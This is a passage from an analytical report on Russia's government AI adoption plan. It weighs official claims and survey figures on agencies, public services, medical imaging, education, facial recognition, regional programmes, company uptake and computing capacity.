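| Leading | 85–100 | 2 | Federal Tax Service (89), labour and employment service (89) |
| Progressive | 55–84 | 7 | Industry and trade ministry (79), communications regulator Roskomnadzor (74), National Guard (71) |
| Basic | 25–54 | 11 | Justice ministry (52), emergencies ministry (40), energy ministry (31) |
| Initial | 0–24 | 32 | Education ministry (15), health ministry (12), labour ministry (12) |

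Nine federal agencies scored zero on the index, two years after the old federal project's deadline for every agency to be carrying out AI measures. One of the nine was Roszdravnadzor, the health care watchdog, which registers AI programs as medical devices. Roskomnadzor, which blocks websites, and the National Guard, which polices protests, each scored about six times as high as the health ministry. These scores are weak evidence about AI use in clinics, because the index covers only federal offices and regional governments run most Russian hospitals.

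The scoring is also odd in that an agency could earn up to 7.5 points for taking part in AI hackathons but no more than 6.67 for using AI in its main work. Use and measured effects made up 40 of the 100 points, and the rest came from areas such as planning, staff and data. RANEPA checked the agencies' supporting documents and visited six of the nine best performers, so the high scores are more reliable than the low ones. An agency near the bottom may have used more AI than it reported.

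The agencies listed 110 AI systems, of which 90 were in use. A third were for monitoring and control, such as checking data sent in by supervised organisations, and about a sixth were for dealing with the public. The oldest, a forest fire detector, dates from 2005. More systems entered service in 2022, before chatbots became common in offices, than in any other year. The index is therefore a fair baseline for AI in general but a poor one for the generative AI that Putin promoted in November 2025.

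### What an assistant does with a request

The digital ministry has not published the design of the AI agents it is testing for officials, but such systems usually work similarly. An official at the agriculture ministry might, for example, draft a rule requiring farmers to report their cattle every month and want to know whether farmers already have to supply the same figures.

1. The official uploads the draft and types the question.
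2. The program turns the question into several searches and runs them on a database of laws and orders.
3. It picks out the passages closest in meaning to the draft and passes them to a language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, with references to the passages.
5. An agent can go further. It might look up which figures the livestock register already holds, draft an amendment and prepare a letter to the statistics service.
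6. The official checks the result and decides what to do with it.

An official who looks up the model's references will easily notice if it has cited an order that does not exist or that the government has repealed. A failed search is much harder to catch. If the program misses an existing order on cattle, the model replies that there is no duplication, and the answer reads just as well as a correct one. The official would have to repeat the search by hand to find the mistake, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. An agent can also carry the mistake into the amendment and the letter.

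The government's staff office, which prepares cabinet decisions, already uses such tools. In June 2026 it finished testing Russian AI services on three tasks, according to RT: finding excessive requirements in draft documents, summarising court practice and predicting disputes between agencies. The first two resemble the cattle example. For the third, a program would need earlier drafts and the ministries' objections to them. It could probably learn patterns that experienced staff already know, such as the finance ministry's objections to spending.

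### The double-digit claim

Grigorenko, who headed the staff office until October 2026, said that month that AI had made the office far more efficient. CNews called the gain "double-digit" in its headline but severalfold in the article. A week later he told Vesti that if AI handles all routine operations, decisions become several times faster and productivity rises by double digits. He cited as an example a microphone in his own office that records meetings and drafts the minutes.

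Neither account specifies what the office measured, the starting value or a comparison group. The "if" in the Vesti interview makes the statement partly a forecast. The office had more than 40 AI services by then, but nobody has said they handled all its routine work.

Both figures can be right. If AI cuts the time an official spends on meeting minutes and searches from one hour of an eight-hour day to 15 minutes, those tasks go four times faster, and the official can get about 10 percent more done overall. If checking the drafts takes another 20 minutes, the gain falls to about 5 percent. A claim of double-digit growth therefore depends on how much of the day AI affects and whether the estimate includes checking time.

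The timing raises further doubts. The office began introducing AI about a year before the claim, but Grigorenko spoke only in July of extending the services from a trial to the whole office (Kashevarova, 2026, *Grigorenko Says the Government's Staff Office Is Introducing 40 AI Services*). That leaves about three months of wide use, over the summer. He also said the technology was forcing changes in how the administration is organised. If departments changed their procedures at the same time, some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

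The office itself gave a rival explanation in a press release that Izvestia carried on 15 June. It said staff now carried out 100 percent of their assignments properly, and credited faster document processing and better internal procedures introduced under Grigorenko. The summary of the release does not mention AI. The office announced the end of its AI trial the next day. AI may have contributed to the June result, but a score of 100 percent cannot rise, so the October claim must refer to something else, such as working hours.

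AI plausibly saves the office time, since language models are good at drafting minutes and searching documents, but there is no good evidence of how much. The office could still produce some by comparing the departments in the trial with those that got the services later, using the number of documents per employee and the share returned for correction.

### Answering the public

Most Russians will meet government AI through the Gosuslugi portal and its assistant, Robot Max. Anton Raduzhan, an official at the digital ministry, told a round table in the upper house of parliament in October that the assistant, which used to match keywords, now uses large language models to work out what people mean, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. Someone who types "my husband died, what about his car" may need advice on inheritance, but a keyword search could send her to the page on registering a new vehicle.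 Raduzhan said the robot helps even when people word their requests confusingly, and that it frees human operators for unusual cases. The newspaper gives no error rate.

For 2026 the ministry wants Robot Max to provide the 50 most popular services through dialogue and answer questions on more than 500 new topics. It also plans to put the assistant on 1,200 websites of federal and regional authorities, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The share of people who get a correct answer at the first attempt would be a better measure of the assistant's usefulness to them than these targets, which measure how widely the ministry installs it.

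In June the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, announced that a prototype of a national AI assistant based on Gosuslugi was in development, according to Interfax. Prime Minister Mishustin said in October that federal, regional and local authorities would also get ready-made Russian AI tools through Gostech, the state's shared software platform, CNews reported. A small town could then offer an assistant without hiring developers. But a mistake about child benefit, for example, could appear in hundreds of offices at once, though the developers could also correct it everywhere at the same time. The government intends to allow only sovereign models in critical infrastructure, according to Prime.

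Mistaken advice is difficult to appeal. If a welfare office refuses a payment, the applicant can challenge the refusal in court. But if an AI assistant wrongly tells a pensioner that she does not qualify, she may never apply, so there is no refusal to challenge. Officials left rules on liability for AI's results to later acts, www1.ru reported, so judges may settle some of these questions first. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026) describes a nationwide study of lower court rulings, announced in May, that should produce common guidance on liability and damages. The study can only cover disputes that reach a court, and the pensioner's probably would not.

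Requests to the state also contain a lot of personal data. People who write to a deputy about a pension or a hospital give their address, income and often their illnesses. In October, State Duma deputy Dmitry Shatunov planned to test Russian and foreign models on legislation, briefing notes and such letters, according to the business site RB.ru. Staff would have to remove names and other personal details before using a foreign online service.

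Realnoe Vremya's *AI will be trained on government data* reports a government plan to develop software that tests models trained on state data, with research in 2025 and 2026. The software's declared purpose is to find threats to state security and defence. A model that revealed one citizen's tax debts to another might pass this test unless the developers also check for leaks of personal data. The experts Realnoe Vremya interviewed saw many risks in training on government data but disagreed about how to deal with the consequences.

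### Laboratory tests

In a list of instructions published in April 2026, Putin told the government and the regions to introduce AI for interpreting laboratory tests, together with the Moscow city government, with a report due by 1 December. According to www1.ru, the same list asked the government to consider Russian digital assistants for health care and the synchronisation of information systems, with a report due by 1 August. In October he also asked for a report on wider use of AI in X-rays and tomography, due by 1 December, according to RIA Novosti.

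All three dates are for reports, so officials can meet them by describing trials and plans.

A laboratory usually sets the normal range of a blood test so that about 95 percent of healthy people fall within it. If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real tests are partly related, so the true figure is lower, but false alarms are still common. Doctors therefore look at the pattern of results. Low haemoglobin together with low iron stores suggests iron deficiency, while a single value just outside the range often means nothing.

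A program could do the same for thousands of patients and compare each result with earlier ones. A slow fall in haemoglobin over three years can be a warning sign even if every value is still normal. To detect this, the program needs the patient's history, which may be spread across several clinics' systems, so the laboratory project can work well only if those systems are synchronised. Laboratories also use different machines and sometimes different units, so a program trained on Moscow data could misread results from a small hospital in Siberia.

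### Moscow's X-rays

Russian clinics already use AI for medical images, though still as an experiment, www1.ru reports. It is most common in X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Some digital assistants also read a patient's electronic record and complaints and suggest a diagnosis. The doctor can treat the suggestion as a second opinion but still makes the final decision.

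Moscow has the largest programme. Since 2020 the city's Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine has run an experiment in which clinics send medical images through a central system to AI programs from several developers. A program marks possible abnormalities and returns its assessment. A radiologist then looks at the image, accepts or rejects the marks and signs the report.

*AI-Based CXR First Reading* (Vasilev et al., 2023), a study by researchers at the center, first tested software from the South Korean company Lunit on a selected set of chest X-rays. It then compared the software's results on 4,752 X-rays from everyday practice with the reports of 226 radiologists.

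| | Selected X-rays | Everyday practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of abnormal X-rays it flagged) | 90 percent | 77 percent |
| Specificity (share of normal X-rays it passed) | 89 percent | 81 percent |

If 100 of every 1,000 patients have something wrong, the program, at the rates from everyday practice, finds 77 of them, misses 23 and raises a false alarm for 171 healthy people. More than two-thirds of its alarms are false. At the rates from the selected X-rays, it would miss only ten patients and raise 99 false alarms. The radiologists' reports are not a perfect standard, and experts judged many of the false alarms to be real but harmless findings. The software is also several years old. Still, the drop in accuracy is a good reason to distrust results from selected images, which a developer is likely to quote when selling to a clinic.

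The study compares a program with doctors, but patients need to know whether a doctor with AI does better than a doctor without it. Strong evidence on this for breast cancer screening comes from Sweden, where Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. Doctors in the AI group found at least as many cancers with 44 percent less reading. The result may not apply to other programs or to chest X-rays in Russia.

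A program's mistakes can also mislead doctors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists in Germany classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and only about 20 percent when it was not. Very experienced radiologists also did worse with wrong suggestions, but were still right almost half the time. The rule that the doctor decides therefore protects patients less than it seems to, especially in a busy clinic with junior staff. One remedy is for doctors to record their own opinion before seeing the program's, but this takes time and reduces the savings officials hope for.

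The rule also favours developers, because a radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it even if a program drew attention to the wrong lung. The health ministry could collect such errors from all clinics and publish them by program, so that hospitals know about a program's errors before they buy it.

### Schools and universities

In education, the government mostly counts how many people learn about AI. More than a thousand schools offer an extracurricular course on it for pupils from the fifth to the eleventh year, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Russia has roughly 40,000 schools, so the course reaches two or three percent of them, and only the pupils who choose it. Other pupils will still use chatbots for homework. An ordinary lesson on how to check a chatbot's answer would reach many more children and not need a specialist teacher.

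The Top-AI programme trains developers, data and systems architects, analysts and researchers. It has 22 universities, with an average of about 430 students each, in 13 of Russia's more than 80 regions. Concentrating advanced training makes sense because good lecturers and powerful computers are scarce. But it is less helpful to hospitals in regions without such a university, where students may leave to study and not return.

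The number of AI graduates must grow by about 13 percent a year to rise from 8,500 in 2025 to the strategy's target of 15,500 in 2030. That is much slower than the reported growth since 2022, so the target looks reachable if the definition of an AI graduate stays the same.

The graduate figures don't show whether the country needs that many. The government's announcement compares the 8,500 with the plan but not with the number of vacancies. The 2024 strategy acknowledges a shortage of specialists, but a company that complains of a shortage may want an engineer with five years' experience, which universities cannot supply. Shortages can also exist alongside unemployed graduates if most of the jobs are in Moscow or if ministries pay much less than Sberbank.

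AI may reduce the demand for beginners. According to RT, Putin has said that it could replace junior and mid-level employees. New AI graduates also start as junior employees, and language models now write much of the routine code that such employees used to write. Data on vacancies and starting salaries by level of experience would show whether this is happening.

Ministries and clinics also need a different kind of training, because few of them will build a model. Their doctors need to notice when a program is wrong, their lawyers need to know what an AI assistant tends to miss, and their buyers need to be able to read a test report. Short courses for existing staff could help the adoption plan more than another thousand developers would, but these staff do not count towards the 15,500.

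### Cameras and protesters

Face recognition is one of the Russian state's most widespread uses of AI. Moscow's system turns a face on camera into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for people on a watch list. If two sets are similar enough, the police get an alert. The cameras help catch criminals and find missing people, which is how Moscow officials defend them, but the police have also used them against the government's opponents.

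The best documented case is Nikolay Glukhin's. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and detained him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The Russian government had argued that the police acted lawfully.

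In an investigation published in March 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. A month later Moscow's military commissar, Maxim Loktev, said the authorities would use the city's video surveillance to locate men due for conscription. Independent Russian media have reported that police detained such men in the metro. It is harder to establish whether a camera alert or an ordinary document check led the police to each man.

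These systems are older than the adoption plan, and officials have not mentioned them when describing the draft. But an agency might count more cameras as progress towards its indicators. Better assistants for ministries could also make surveillance cheaper. A program that finds duplicate reporting rules in thousands of documents can just as easily search thousands of letters or social media posts for criticism of the war.

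People have little chance of challenging a facial recognition match. Glukhin had difficulty proving that the police had used the technology, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. If the police had to record every match and make the record available to the person concerned and to a judge, people could contest mistakes and abuses, and the police could still look for a missing child. The Strasbourg court can no longer press Russia for such a rule, because Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022 and passed a law that year against carrying out the court's newer judgments, including the one in Glukhin's case.

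## Adoption in the regions and in companies

Regional governments run most of the clinics and schools that the adoption plan covers, and companies would have to produce most of its economic gain. Moscow and the financial sector account for most of the AI spending that Russian organisations report, while many other regions and industries have barely begun to use AI.

### The Moscow Region

Authorities in the Moscow Region, which surrounds the capital but does not include it, count 67 AI projects and claim that they save 2.5 billion roubles a year. For several years they have used cameras to check whether courtyards and rubbish collection points are clean, and a voice robot to take calls from patients who want to see a doctor. Programs also mark suspicious areas in medical images.

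The claim comes without a calculation. The claimed saving averages about 37 million roubles per project. If an employee costs the region 1.2 million roubles a year, the total equals the annual cost of about 2,100 employees, and job cuts on that scale would be easy to see in the payroll. More probably, much of the total is money the region believes it would otherwise have spent, for example on inspectors to walk round the courtyards. Such savings can be real, but their size depends on how many inspectors the region would have hired. Assuming a daily visit to every courtyard would produce a huge figure, even if nobody paid for daily visits before the cameras were installed.

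For comparison, companies and state bodies in the region spent a total of 1.9 billion roubles on AI in 2025, according to Sostav.ru's *Moscow Accounted for 92% of Russia's AI Spending in 2025* (2026). The annual savings the authorities claim are therefore larger than the whole region's AI spending that year. That is possible, because systems bought earlier continue to save money, but it would be an unusually good return. Other regions have a reason to ask for the details, because Governor Vorobyov wants successful AI systems to become compulsory across the country, and his region's projects are obvious candidates.

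The region uses AI more widely than most. In 2024 more than 30 percent of its executive bodies used it, according to preliminary survey results published by HSE University. The other two leading regions were Yugra and Yamal, which produce much of Russia's oil and gas. All three can pay for experiments that a poorer region would have to weigh against basic needs such as school repairs.

### Tatarstan's five-year programme

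Tatarstan plans to spend 1 billion roubles from its own budget on AI in 2026 and 5 billion over five years, according to its Ministry of Digitalization. This is a large increase from 2025, when all organisations in the republic together spent 417 million roubles on AI. But it is only about 250 roubles per resident a year, and because the later years also average 1 billion, inflation will gradually reduce what the money buys.

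| Area | What the republic promises |
|---|---|
| Schools | AI clubs in 100 schools for over 3,500 children, and yearly training for all 623 computer science teachers |
| Colleges | AI courses in all 35 colleges with IT programmes, for 1,500 students a year |
| Public administration | Ten new AI agents a year, starting in 2026 with the justice ministry, the civil registry and the housing inspectorate, among others |
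| GosPrompt, a state AI service | More than 3,000 users, with a version for each industry |
| Science | Two laboratories in 2026, each with an industrial partner |

GosPrompt is to look for illegal mining in video footage, and other programs are to check building estimates and warn doctors about harmful combinations of medicines. The republic will also buy servers every year and let companies test AI on them before investing. This is a sensible use of public money because a factory can find out cheaply that a system does not work for it.

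The Algarysh–AI grant scheme pays for students' courses, travel and living costs, in Russia or abroad. In return, the students must work in their field in Tatarstan for at least three years. Few regions can compete with Moscow salaries, so this condition may help local employers more than the extra college places.

The ministry promises AI "independent of external suppliers", but it also plans to fine-tune global models on regional data. Pupils will also build their first agents with n8n, a program from a Berlin company. Under the July law, a fine-tuned foreign model could get national status at best, not sovereign status.

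All the targets in the table count people, courses or systems. Hours saved would be a better measure. The ministry cites an estimate by the consultancy J'son & Partners that AI can save employees up to 12 hours a week. If each of the 3,000 GosPrompt users saved that much, the republic would gain 36,000 hours a week, or the work of 900 full-time employees. Even a quarter of that would be noticeable, and the ministry could check for such savings by asking a few departments what their staff now do with the time.

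### Kostroma and Novosibirsk

Kostroma, one of the poorer regions of central Russia, spent 1.4 billion roubles on AI in 2025, the fourth-highest figure in the country. The region lies north-east of Moscow and has fewer than 600,000 people, so it spent about 2,500 roubles per resident, compared with about 100 in Tatarstan.

The figure probably reflects spending by a single company, Sovcombank. It is one of Russia's largest banks, has its registered office in Kostroma, and could easily spend more than a billion roubles on AI. This is a guess, because the published statistics do not name companies. If it is right, the figure is almost no guide to AI use in Kostroma's hospitals or farms.

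The same problem affects the figure for Moscow. Sostav.ru, citing an analysis of state statistics by the audit network FinExpertiza, reports that the city accounted for 161.8 billion roubles, or 92 percent of the national total. A bank with its head office in Moscow may record spending there on a system that its branches in Siberia use. Organisations that use AI are spread across the country much more evenly than the recorded spending. An earlier HSE University analysis found that only 10.7 percent of them were in Moscow and 7.8 percent in the Moscow Region, while more than half were outside both and outside the 11 regions whose capitals have over a million people.

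AI spending in Novosibirsk, home to one of Russia's main scientific centres, fell by 26.2 percent in 2025, to 219.3 million roubles, according to the business news outlet RBC. Total AI spending across Russia nearly doubled that year. Organisations in Novosibirsk may still have used AI as much as before, on servers they bought in 2024. Spending on machines and equipment for AI also fell nationally in 2025, by almost half, to 29.2 billion roubles.

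### What the yearly ranking rewards

In November 2025, Putin asked for the speed of AI adoption to become the most important indicator in the yearly ranking of the regions' digital transformation. Which regions rank highest will depend on how officials measure speed.

| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies using AI in January | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| Agencies using AI in December | 37 percent | 10 percent |
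| Increase in percentage points | 7 | 5 |
| Growth relative to January | 23 percent | 100 percent |

If officials compare growth rates in AI adoption instead of percentage points, poor regions rank above rich ones. This helps regions that started late, but it also lets a region move up by installing a program in three offices that had none.

Under both methods a governor gains most from tools that every office can switch on within a month. The slower work of connecting clinics' records brings no points until it is finished, even though the laboratory project that Putin ordered depends on it. A ranking based on speed also discourages regions from closing a system that does not work, because the governor would fall in the table, whereas a company saves money by ending a bad trial. Officials could reduce this problem by counting only systems that a good share of the staff still use a year after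 installation.

Poorer regions may gain more from the ready-made tools on the Gostech platform than from any place in the ranking.

### How many companies use AI

Ivan Chebeskov, a deputy finance minister, said in June 2026 that more than 70 percent of Russian companies already used AI and that the share would soon reach 100 percent, according to RIA Novosti's *Finance Ministry Forecasts That All Russian Companies Will Switch to AI* (2026). Three days earlier, Business Magazine's *One in Seven Russian Companies Adopts Generative AI, Study Finds* (2026) had reported on a Bank of Russia survey of 14,700 companies outside the financial sector, in which 14.3 percent used generative AI and about another fifth planned to.

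The figure from the state statistics service, Rosstat, is lower still. In *The Spread of AI in Organisations of Different Sizes*, Skorokhodov and Kovaleva (2026) of HSE University report that 4.8 percent of the organisations Rosstat surveys used AI in 2024. The survey covers large and medium-sized organisations, including public ones, but leaves out small businesses. The share was 4.1 percent among organisations with up to 100 employees, 6 percent with 101–250, 8.3 percent with 251–500 and 14.9 percent with more than 500. Rosstat's definition of AI covers programs that process images, sound or text, programs that support decisions, and technologies that make AI itself more efficient.

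Chebeskov's figure is similar to one from Yandex and the consultancy Yakov and Partners that covers only large companies. They found that 71 percent of these companies used generative AI in at least one business function, according to akm.ru's *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* (2026). Another consultancy, Strategy Partners, wrote in March 2026 that 97 percent of companies were introducing AI but fewer than 15 percent had reached industrial use.

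| Survey | Who it covers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosstat, data for 2024 | Large and medium-sized organisations | Five groups of AI technology | 4.8 percent |
| Bank of Russia, 2026 | 14,700 non-financial companies | Generative AI | 14.3 percent |
| Yakov and Partners with Yandex, 2025 | 150 technical directors of large companies | Generative AI in at least one function | 71 percent |
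| Strategy Partners, 2026 | Companies | Introducing AI at any stage | 97 percent |

Timing explains part of the gap, since chatbots spread quickly after 2024. The respondents also differed. A technical director who agrees to an interview about AI probably works at a company that uses it, and one trial in the marketing department is enough for the company to count as a user. An employee who fills in a Rosstat form may not know that colleagues use a chatbot.

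Survey results also differ on whether large or small organisations use AI more. Large organisations lead in Rosstat's data, and CNews reported in September that HSE University's analysis of newer Rosstat surveys again found them the most active. The Bank of Russia found small businesses and service companies ahead. Both findings can be true if large organisations buy and install AI systems while a small café or repair shop uses a chatbot to write its advertisements.

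How demanding the adoption plan is depends on which estimate of current AI use it starts from. A target of 80 percent of companies by 2030 would be trivial if 70 percent already use AI, and close to impossible if only 5 percent do. Rosstat's survey is the best available baseline because it covers organisations in every region, uses a fixed definition and can be repeated each year, though it needs to include small firms.

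By Rosstat's count, Russia is well behind the rich countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts the average share of businesses using AI in 2025 at 20 percent, and at more than 52 percent among large ones, Kommersant reports. The OECD's figures are a year newer than Rosstat's and come from different surveys, so the comparison probably overstates the gap.

Among the organisations in Rosstat's survey that use AI, 52 percent use it in marketing and sales, and 51 percent each in producing goods or services and in managing staff. Only 15 percent use it in logistics and transport. The largest organisations are the most likely to develop their own programs, and 38 percent of them also use free software.

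Spending is much more concentrated. Organisations spent 176.1 billion roubles on introducing and using AI in 2025, up from 90.3 billion in 2024. Finance and insurance companies increased their spending by 90.7 billion, or 159.6 percent, according to CNews, which means they spent about 147 billion, or 84 percent of the total. Their increase was larger than the national one, so spending in the rest of the economy fell, from about 33 billion roubles to 29 billion.

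AI spending did grow in some other sectors, such as real estate and transport, so it must have fallen more steeply in the rest. One year is too short to establish a trend, and a few big purchases can change the totals. But the widely quoted doubling of Russian AI spending came almost entirely from finance, where companies would probably have bought AI without a national plan.

### Why 37 billion and 357 billion can both be right

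Prime Minister Mishustin said on 24 November 2026 that services for developing and introducing AI were worth nearly 37 billion roubles in 2025, three times the 2022 level, Vedomosti reported. In October, Vesti reported a forecast by the software company Orion soft that large businesses would spend up to 237 billion roubles on AI in 2026 and 357 billion in 2027.

Mishustin's figure is what suppliers earned from certain services in a past year, while Orion soft's is what buyers might spend in a future year. Suppose a bank spends 100 million roubles on an assistant for its call centre, with 20 million going to an outside developer, 50 million to servers and 30 million to the bank's own programmers. A count of development services would include only the 20 million, but a survey of spending would include the whole 100 million. Adding the two figures would therefore count the developer's fee twice.

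Rosstat's figure of 176.1 billion roubles for 2025 is more comparable to the forecast because it also measures buyers' spending. It covers public bodies and medium-sized organisations as well as large companies.

Sales of these services grew by about 45 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. They need to grow by only 10 percent a year to reach the strategy's target of 60 billion roubles in 2030, and part of that growth will come from inflation. Either the target was too low or the government expects growth to slow sharply.

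Orion soft expects large Russian businesses in 2026 to use 912.5 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read or write. That is exactly 2.5 trillion a day for 365 days, so the calculation probably began with a round number, and the forecast is much less solid than its precise figures suggest. CNews' *Large Russian Businesses May Use 912.5 Trillion AI Tokens in 2026* (2026) rightly calls it a scenario.

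Orion soft's forecast spending works out at an average of about 260 roubles per million tokens in 2026 and almost the same in 2027, when it expects 1.37 quadrillion tokens to be used. In this forecast, AI does not become cheaper to use. If the average price halved, the same use in 2027 would cost about 180 billion roubles, and spending would fall while adoption grew. Orion soft sells software for corporate data centres and benefits if its customers expect rapid growth.

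### Trials that do not pay

Many Russian companies have tried generative AI without making it part of their regular work. According to www1.ru (2026), which cites an article in Vedomosti, the consultancy Intellectual Analytics asked 50 of the largest organisations about the pilot projects they started in 2025, and only 7–10 percent of the projects had reached full use. Some of the others were still running or being reworked, so the site's claim that companies had "postponed or closed" the other 90 percent goes too far. Experts put the share that companies had curtailed at 30–40 percent.

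That is not a bad result, since some pilots were only a few months old when the survey ended in February 2026, and companies run pilots partly to find out what does not work. A firm that tries ten ideas and keeps the one that saves money may do better than a firm that installs its first idea everywhere. The findings are worse for the plan's timetable, because an official who counts pilots as adoption in 2027 may find that most of them have ended by 2028.

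Cost is another obstacle. The cloud company MWS Cloud calculated that installing a leading language model cost an average of 38.8 million roubles in the summer of 2026, up from 13.7 million a year earlier, according to CNews. If an employee costs 1.5 million roubles a year, a company now has to save 26 employee-years of work to recover the money, compared with nine a year earlier. A bank with thousands of clerks can do that quickly, but a furniture factory with 60 workers probably never will. MWS Cloud rents out computing power, so it benefits if customers think installing their own model is expensive, but its calculation is consistent with the lead of large organisations in Rosstat's survey.

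Time saved is also hard to turn into money. Savings from staff cuts often do not cover even what a company has invested in professional AI, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the Data Fusion'26 conference* (2026), which summarises an April conference session. If a program saves each of eight accountants half an hour a day, the firm gains four hours, which is only half of one accountant's working day and not enough to cut a position. It profits only if it reorganises the work so that seven people can do it, or gives the eight other useful work.

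In 2025 HSE University wrote that a relatively small share of enterprises used AI successfully and that it expected mass adoption by 2035. The adoption plan ends in 2030, five years earlier.

### Putin's argument about labour shortages

On 19 August 2026, at a Kremlin meeting on changing the structure of the economy by 2030, Putin called for higher productivity through industrial robots, autonomous systems, digital platforms and AI. According to Prime, he said this was "especially important" given the shortage of workers in some industries.

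The argument is sound, though limited. Russian unemployment was only a little over 2 percent in 2025, so most companies could not grow by hiring unemployed people. A shortage also changes the cost comparison. If a factory turns away orders worth 10 million roubles because it cannot find a quality inspector, it should compare the price of an AI system with the value of those orders, which may be far more than an inspector's salary.

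But AI eases a labour shortage only if it can do the jobs that employers cannot fill. Most of the reported money goes into finance, and the most common use is marketing and sales. A bank's chatbot may free a hundred call centre employees, but few of them will become welders or nurses, and those who do will need training and may have to move. Industrial robots fit Putin's argument better than language models do, though the plan's market for Russian foundation models depends on language models.

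Research on employment partly supports him. Larisa Smirnykh, an economist at HSE University, found that AI reduced the number of employees in small and large enterprises but increased it in medium-sized ones, according to the university's *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Employment in Russian Companies*. Medium-sized firms that grow using AI compete for the same scarce workers. The firms that shrank may have bought AI because they could not replace people who left.

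Another study, summarised by HSE University, found that highly qualified specialists who regularly use generative AI earn up to 41.8 percent more than others. The researchers describe this only as a correlation. It does not prove that the tools raise productivity, because well-paid people in Moscow offices are more likely to have access to them. Comparing the same employees' output before and after they got access would be much better evidence.

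### Driverless trucks and delivery robots

AI could replace workers directly in transport. In November Mishustin said that autonomous trucks had driven more than 20 million kilometres on federal highways in four years and that delivery robots had completed over 2 million orders, according to the news agency Moskva. Driverless taxis were being tested in Moscow.

These totals represent little labour. A long-distance driver covers roughly 100,000 kilometres a year, so the trucks have done the work of about 50 drivers over the four years. If a courier delivers 20 orders a day on 250 days a year, the robots have done about 400 years of one courier's work. To fill 10,000 vacancies for drivers, the trucks would have to cover a billion kilometres a year, about 200 times their annual average so far.

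Even 50 may be too high an estimate of the number of drivers replaced. When companies began carrying goods in autonomous trucks on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg in 2023, an engineer still rode in each cab. Such a truck needs as many people as an ordinary one, and an engineer costs more than a driver. The trips still helped developers accumulate the millions of kilometres they need to show that a truck is safe with no one on board.

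Self-driving trucks only bring savings once the engineer leaves the cab. If one remote operator could watch ten trucks, five people could do the work of 50 drivers, and the trucks could also run through the night without rest breaks. Motorways are the easiest place to start because they have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but a driver would still have to take the goods from the motorway to a warehouse in the city.

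## Chips, data centres, electricity and money

Russia has enough electricity, and probably enough money, to give its ministries and clinics AI assistants by 2030. Advanced AI chips are harder to get, because Russian factories cannot make them and the countries that design and produce most of them forbid their sale to Russia. How badly this limits the plan depends on how much computing its measures need.

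### Training a model and serving it

Developers train a large model once, on thousands of chips that work for weeks. Serving the model means running it to answer people's requests, and this goes on for as long as anyone uses it. Engineers estimate the work with two rules of thumb, which measure text in tokens:

*training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

*serving calculations = 2 × parameters × tokens read and written*

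Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and the government uses it for an assistant on the Gosuslugi portal. People send the assistant 10 million requests a day, and each takes 3,000 tokens, mostly passages of law that the assistant looks up. The chips are Nvidia A100s, a 2020 design that can do up to 312 trillion calculations a second. Training might run at 40 percent of this speed, but answering requests might run at only 10 percent because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

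| | Training the model | Serving it for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Chips needed | 3,776 for 44 days | 670 on average, 2,000 at the busiest times |

Answering a day's questions takes a thousandth of the calculations that training the model took. But the government has to keep 2,000 chips available around the clock, and in less than three months this takes as much chip time as training did.

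The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An AI agent that calls the model ten times for each request would need 20,000 chips at the busiest times, while a model with 3 billion parameters would need 200. Training a model and running an assistant also need different kinds of data centre. In training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they should be close together and linked by very fast connections. An assistant can run on small groups of chips in different cities, and some of the chips can be old. Russia could therefore have enough computing for Gosuslugi and still be unable to train a model that competes with the best.

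### How much computing Russia has

No outsider knows how many AI chips Russia has, because Russian companies have good reason to hide chips they bought despite sanctions. The best public evidence concerns five supercomputers that Yandex and Sberbank built for AI. Yandex started Lyapunov in 2020 and Chervonenkis and Galushkin in 2021, all with A100 chips, according to the trade site ServerNews. Sberbank's Christofari and Christofari Neo also predate the tighter sanctions, according to a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, and use A100s and the older V100.

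In the table, one unit is the computing power of an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100 chip. The H100 is roughly three times as fast in the arithmetic used for AI.

| System | Chips | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three supercomputers | 3,776 A100 | 1,200 |
| Sberbank's two supercomputers | 792 A100 and 1,200 V100 | 400 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for its V3 model, China, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 2,000 |
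| First stage of xAI's Colossus, United States, 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 |

All five Russian machines together have less than 2 percent of the computing power that a single American data centre had in 2024, and xAI doubled that data centre's capacity within months. Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their worldwide sample and China about 15 percent. The sample covers only a small part of the world's AI chips, but counting the rest is unlikely to bring Russia's total anywhere near China's.

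Russia has slipped in the world supercomputer rankings because others kept building new machines. The Russian supercomputer Chervonenkis ranked 19th before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). By June 2026 it had fallen to 101st while still using the same chips.

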